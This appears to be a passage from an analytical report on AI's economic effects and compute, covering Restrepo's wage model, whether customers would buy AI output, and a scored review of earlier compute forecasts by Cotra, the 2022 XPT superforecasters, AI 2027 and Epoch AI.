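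Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because any group of workers could leave the AI economy and produce what they did before. This holds only if compute and human skill are the sole scarce inputs. If workers also need land and energy, they would have to compete with data centres for them, and total wages could fall. Some workers would lose out in either case.

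Labour's share of income would shrink towards zero as compute grew. At the rates assumed at the start of this section, AI would supply half of all labour within two years of spreading to most of the world's chips. A year later, people would supply about 10 percent of it.

How abruptly wages change depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and wages adjust smoothly. If compute is plentiful, workers' wages can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only they could do. The first AGI would probably be expensive to run, which suggests that wages would adjust gradually at first, but they could soon drop suddenly if running costs fell rapidly.

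Restrepo's model doesn't produce an infinite growth explosion, because it treats compute growth as given. In Erdil and Besiroglu's argument, higher output funds more compute, which can make growth accelerate. The two differ less on whether growth could be explosive by the 30 percent standard. If AI could do all bottleneck work and compute grew 1.9-fold a year, output in Restrepo's model would eventually grow about 90 percent a year.

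Several papers question Restrepo's assumptions. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) allows physical tasks to need far more compute than cognitive ones. People can then keep doing essential physical work for a long time, and labour's share of income stays above zero while they do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is the cost of having people check what AI produces. Without enough checking, companies could deploy large numbers of agents whose output looks useful but isn't.

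### Whether customers would buy the work

The growth models mostly assume there will be enough demand for what AI workers produce. Li and Bye's agent count allows a rough test of this assumption. At current prices, a fifth of the compute they count could earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, but AI companies' revenue is on course for only about $1 trillion. The chips could produce far more than customers seem likely to buy at those prices.

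Months earlier, Sevilla had found signs of the opposite problem, as demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while supply was growing 3.4-fold. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Sevilla estimates included about a million output tokens per person per day. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as much as those at Meta or Apple, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. For requests with very long inputs, the newest chips in use at the end of 2025 could together produce only about 500 million a second.

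Both findings can be right. Sevilla's token totals include free services such as Google's search summaries, so use can grow faster than revenue. If tokens grow tenfold a year and revenue fivefold, average revenue per token halves each year. Li and Bye also count chips that companies will not receive until 2027. There could be a shortage in 2026 and a surplus at the end of 2027, or a shortage for the best models alongside a surplus for cheaper ones.

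The main weakness of the revenue test is that it holds prices constant. A large surplus would push prices down, and customers would buy more. How much more depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. The table assumes that customers would spend $1 trillion at current prices and shows what it would take to sell 2.6 to 5.3 times as much.

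| Price elasticity | Fall in price | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85 to 96% | $0.2 to 0.4 trillion |
| 1 | 62 to 81% | $1 trillion |
| 2 | 38 to 57% | $1.6 to 2.3 trillion |

Revenue does not reach $2.6 trillion in any of these cases. It could if better models made each agent more valuable, which would raise demand at any given price. If demand is weak, lower revenue would make it harder for developers to pay for the next generation of chips, and forecasts of the chip stock after 2027 would be too high.

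The revenue test is also better evidence about today's agents than about AGI. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, according to Potlogea and Ho, so even $5.3 trillion is only about a tenth of that. An AGI that could do nearly all computer work would have a much larger market than current agents, which many companies can use only for coding and other narrow tasks.

### What labour data show so far

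Layoff counts are a poor measure of how far AI is replacing workers. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and one that uses AI instead of hiring doesn't appear in the count. A survey of 1,106 employed US adults, published in August 2026 and listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, captures some of the substitution that layoff counts miss. One in five said AI now does work that they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. But the figure doesn't show how much work moved to AI or whether anyone lost a job as a result.

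Such evidence doesn't yet test forecasts about AGI, because AI cannot yet do most jobs alone. At OpenAI, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed still needed human help. While people still have to do part of each job, AI can make them more productive and raise demand for their labour. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages can rise early in automation and fall later. Steady employment and wages today would therefore fit both the weak-link forecast and a later collapse in wages.

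Compute's share of income would be a more informative measure. In the weak-link model, this share falls as compute becomes abundant, unless AI keeps taking over new tasks. In Restrepo's model, it rises towards 100 percent. Investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks doubled to 1.4 percent of US GDP by early 2026, according to Epoch AI, but companies spent that money in the hope of future income. The test will be whether compute's share of income keeps growing after chips stop being scarce.

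## Checking earlier forecasts against what happened

Several forecasts of AI compute are now old enough to compare with later data. An overall verdict on a forecast isn't very informative, because a sound calculation can give a wrong answer if one input is wrong, and errors in two inputs can cancel out.

### How to score a forecast

Compute forecasts multiply their inputs, so a forecaster can score each input separately. For an amount, such as a number of chips, the score is a ratio. For a growth rate, it is a ratio of logs, because growth compounds:

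> Error in an amount = outcome ÷ forecast
>
> Relative pace = log(actual yearly growth factor) ÷ log(forecast yearly growth factor)

Suppose a forecast puts the world total at 20 million H100e and one company's share at 10 percent, but the actual figures are 40 million and 5 percent. The total is twice the forecast and the share is half, so the errors cancel and the forecast of the company's own chips, 2 million H100e, is exactly right. The errors shouldn't be expected to cancel again a year later.

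The outcome also has to be measured by the same definition the forecast used. Large companies pay less than retail for chips, so an accurate forecast of retail prices would look too high if compared with what those companies paid.

### Cotra's inputs

Cotra's 2020 report on transformative AI had three inputs that can be checked against later data: the price of compute, spending on the largest training run and the rate of algorithmic progress.

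Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years. That means 32 percent more FLOP per dollar each year, close to the historical improvement of about 30 percent that Epoch AI estimates. But in 2022 she decided that her starting estimate of FLOP per dollar had been nearly ten times too low. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists the reasons. A newer chip was two to three times as powerful as the one Cotra had used, big companies paid only a third to a half of the rental price, and utilisation had risen from a third to about half.

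GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, allows a rough test of price and spending together. Epoch AI estimates that it cost about $400 million to train. Dean put OpenAI's largest pretraining run of that period at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that run was GPT-4.5, OpenAI got about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives as its best guess, with wide uncertainty, that no leading company did a substantially larger run in 2025.

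The table compares these figures with Cotra's forecasts and with those of the superforecasters in a 2022 tournament called XPT. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

| Forecast | FLOP per dollar | Cost of the largest run | Implied size of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra in 2020, for 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Cotra in 2022, for 2025 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | $1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
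| XPT superforecasters in 2022, for 2024 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | $35 million | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| GPT-4.5, estimated | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | $400 million | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Cotra's 2020 forecast of the largest training run was close because two errors roughly cancelled. She expected about half as much compute per dollar as OpenAI seems to have got, and 2.5 times as much spending. In 2022 she raised her estimate of compute per dollar nearly tenfold, when doubling it would have been enough. With her original spending forecast, that implied a run about 13 times too large. By then she also thought a billion-dollar run was less likely. With her conservative spending figure of $300 million, the revised forecast would be about four times too high.

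Algorithmic progress was her largest error. She expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three and a half years, or fall about 1.3-fold a year. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, it actually fell about threefold a year. By 2025 this error had compounded to a factor of about 65. She expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The error in algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of that gap. Most of the rest came from physical compute, which also grew faster than she expected.

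Cotra had taken her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one study of six image-recognition models, in which the compute requirement halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve performance on a narrow task than on general ability. Later research suggested that progress is faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones. If she had kept the 16-month figure, her error would have been about a third smaller. She had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model.

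Her 2022 revision moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised its probability by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. The correction to the price of compute explains little of this, because at the 2.4-fold yearly growth her inputs imply after 2025, a tenfold gain brings the date forward by only about two and a half years. A more important reason was that she lowered the threshold for transformative AI to a model that could automate most AI research. She kept her basic rate of algorithmic progress, although she expected greater investment and AI assistance to speed up research.

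In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's newer growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, and the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. This suggests that the original forecast's later date came mostly from its growth rates, though critics at the time argued mainly about the comparison with the brain. The 2030 date could still be wrong, since the compute requirement is a guess.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

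The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. About 30 superforecasters answered each of the questions that match Cotra's inputs.

The superforecasters did worst on spending. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, about a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4.5. At the compute per dollar they forecast, that would buy 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. Dean dates GPT-4's training to mid-2022, so their forecast for the end of 2024 roughly matched a run that OpenAI was doing at about the time of the tournament. They also expected spending to double only every 8.4 years, which implies that the largest run in 2050 would cost about $300 million. GPT-4.5 probably cost more than that 25 years earlier.

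Better information soon improved such forecasts. On a later question about the cost of the most expensive training run, in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, the median forecast was $128 million and the middle half ranged from $60 million to $214 million. The question resolved at $178 million, less than half the estimate for GPT-4.5, so a forecast's score also depends on which cost estimate the judges accept.

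Which forecast did better on price is less clear. Hadshar judged in 2023 that Cotra's revised figure was certain to beat the superforecasters' figure from the tournament, because Epoch AI's estimate of compute per dollar was already outside their 90 percent interval. Yet the superforecasters' figure nearly matches the compute per dollar that OpenAI seems to have got for GPT-4.5, and Cotra's is five times too high. The tournament question used a chip's retail price at release, while the cost of a training run also depends on discounts, utilisation and the equipment around the chips.

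The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, with compute requirements halving every 1.6 years, but they still underestimated it. Epoch AI estimated a halving time of nine months in December 2022. The superforecasters' question covered only image recognition, so their answer was not a direct forecast of progress in language models.

Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model, keeping her estimate of the compute required. The median date for transformative AI moved to about 2090, with a 90 percent interval from 2065 to beyond 2100. The superforecasters' prediction of slow growth in spending was the biggest cause. The experts' individual forecasts were closer to Cotra's by around a factor of ten, but their medians gave similar dates.

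With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives about a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their own median forecast was 3.75 percent. They defined transformative AI as a year of more than 15 percent growth in world output, and they put the chance of such growth by 2100 at 3 percent. These two forecasts are inconsistent, because the chance by 2100 cannot be lower than the chance by 2070. Since their median was so far from the model's result, their poor compute forecasts are evidence against their inputs but only weak evidence about their overall judgement.

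Their record on AI capabilities was also poor. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 tournament questions with known answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts in the field 24.6 percent. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply cautious about all new technology. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

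### AI 2027's compute forecast

In Dean's April 2025 forecast for the scenario *AI 2027*, the world's stock of AI chips grows from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Each year, production grows 1.65-fold, limited by memory and packaging, and new chips become 1.35 times as efficient. The leading developer's share of the stock rises to 15 to 20 percent. That developer uses 6 percent of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each at 50 times human thinking speed.

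Some parts of the forecast already have outcomes, and others can be compared with plans or projections.

| Quantity | Forecast | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | On course for 53 million sold |
| World stock, end of 2027 | 100 million H100e | Projected 90 to 140 million |
| Leading company's share, late 2025 | 9% | 9% of chips sold (OpenAI) |
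| Leading company's compute spending, 2025 | $16 billion | About $16 billion |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned |
| Leading company's power, end of 2027 | 10 gigawatts | OpenAI plans "low double-digit" |
| Largest training run by early 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Probably about 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Speed-up of software progress from AI, end of 2026 | 1.9 times | About 1.5 to 2.2 times at Anthropic |
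| Length of coding task AI does with 80% reliability, end of 2026 | 3 working weeks | About 3 hours in September |

The stock forecast has done well, partly because its errors cancelled. Dean's figure for the end of 2024 was 8.5 million H100e, higher than the roughly 6.7 million that Epoch AI's figures imply, but the stock then tripled in 2025, whereas Dean had expected 2.1-fold growth. Errors are partly cancelling again in 2026. Compared with Dean's forecast, AI companies are on course to spend about 1.7 times as much on data centres, but each new H100e costs about 1.3 times as much, so they get only 1.3 times as many.

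Capabilities have fallen further behind. Even if the length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling every four months, that length will reach three working weeks about a year and a half later than forecast. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, graded overall progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75 percent, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute. The group also judged that AI's contribution to research was behind schedule, but METR's October assessment of Anthropic suggests this contribution has since caught up.

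Nobody can check the forecast of a million copies until the end of 2027, and if no company has superintelligent AI by then, forecasters will learn little about the calculation from the outcome. They can still check its assumptions.

Dean begins with a model of 10 trillion parameters on 1,000 specialised chips, each equivalent to 100 H100s in arithmetic and 200 in memory bandwidth. The chips have enough memory to run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. The developer could instead run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second, but total output would be 15 times lower. By the end of 2027, Dean expects 10,000 of these chips and a model that is one fifth the size but far more capable than any human. The smaller size depends on AI making research about 2,000 times as fast, so the forecast number of copies already includes the effect of a software explosion.

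The headline count also looks too high for the hardware. A million copies at 500 words a second produce about 670 million tokens a second. With a two-trillion-parameter model that uses all its weights for every token, this takes 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which exceeds the combined peak 8-bit speed of a million H100e. A model that uses only some of its weights for each token might need a quarter as much, or about a third of the peak. That is still more than three times the utilisation that chips running agents with long contexts are likely to reach. A later table in Dean's supplement gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second for the last quarter of 2027, about 40 percent of the headline output. That figure is safer to quote, though it is probably too high as well.

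### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI projected that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would be feasible by 2030. "Feasible" meant that power, chips and other physical inputs would allow it. The projection therefore needs one score for whether such a run was possible and another for whether anyone chose to do it.

The forecast still looks sound about what is possible. The run would occupy about 57 million H100e for 100 days. The slower projection, extended to the end of 2030, gives a world stock of about 700 million H100e, so a developer with 15 percent of it could do the run on roughly half its chips. Those chips would draw 47 gigawatts at the efficiency of a GB200, or about 19 if efficiency improves 26 percent a year for four years, as in the trend Dean uses. OpenAI already plans for more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, although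 spread over many sites.

The figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for the largest training run at the end of 2030 looks too high as a prediction of what developers will do. Steady growth from GPT-4 to that figure would have brought the largest run to about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. GPT-4.5 took an estimated 3 × 10²⁶, and most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶. Starting from 1 to 3 × 10²⁶, training runs would have to grow five- to sevenfold a year to reach the 2030 figure. If they grew 3.3-fold a year, they would end up 6 to 17 times too small. However, a company may have done a much larger run in secret, and developers could still decide to put far more of their chips into one model.

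### Errors that recur

The tournament's worst miss came from extrapolating one input alone. Some teams pointed out that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, and most low forecasts multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. Teams also argued that cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the cost of larger models. But better returns on compute gave developers a reason to spend more. A forecast of spending therefore has to consider both what companies could afford and what they would gain, as Cotra's did.

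Another common mistake is to mix chips sold with chips in operation. Dean's forecast of 18 million for the end of 2025 is 10 percent below the 20 million sold, but 13 to 50 percent above the 12 to 16 million running. Sales are the right comparison because the forecast adds up production. Mixing the two also distorts estimates based on a company's share. OpenAI had 11 to 15 percent of the chips in operation, and applying that share to all chips sold would give it 2.2 to 3 million H100e instead of 1.7 million.

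Forecasters also confuse how much compute is available with how much a training run will use. Dean's forecast of OpenAI's total compute was good, but his forecast of its training runs was about ten times too high. He assumed that a leading developer would spend 40 percent of its compute on training runs and about 5 percent on research experiments. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 show roughly the reverse, though the categories don't match exactly. Treating Epoch AI's 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP as the expected size of a training run in 2030 makes the same mistake, because that figure estimates how large a run could be.

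Finally, people often quote a median without its interval. Cotra's median of 2050 became the best-known result of her report, but her model also gave an 8 percent chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030 and a 22 percent chance that it would still be unaffordable in 2100. Even that range was probably too narrow. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research pointed out that the model used single values for the price trend and algorithmic progress. If Cotra had given algorithmic progress a range from 1.3-fold to threefold a year, the model would have put much more weight on early dates, and its users would have seen how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress, the input she had studied least.
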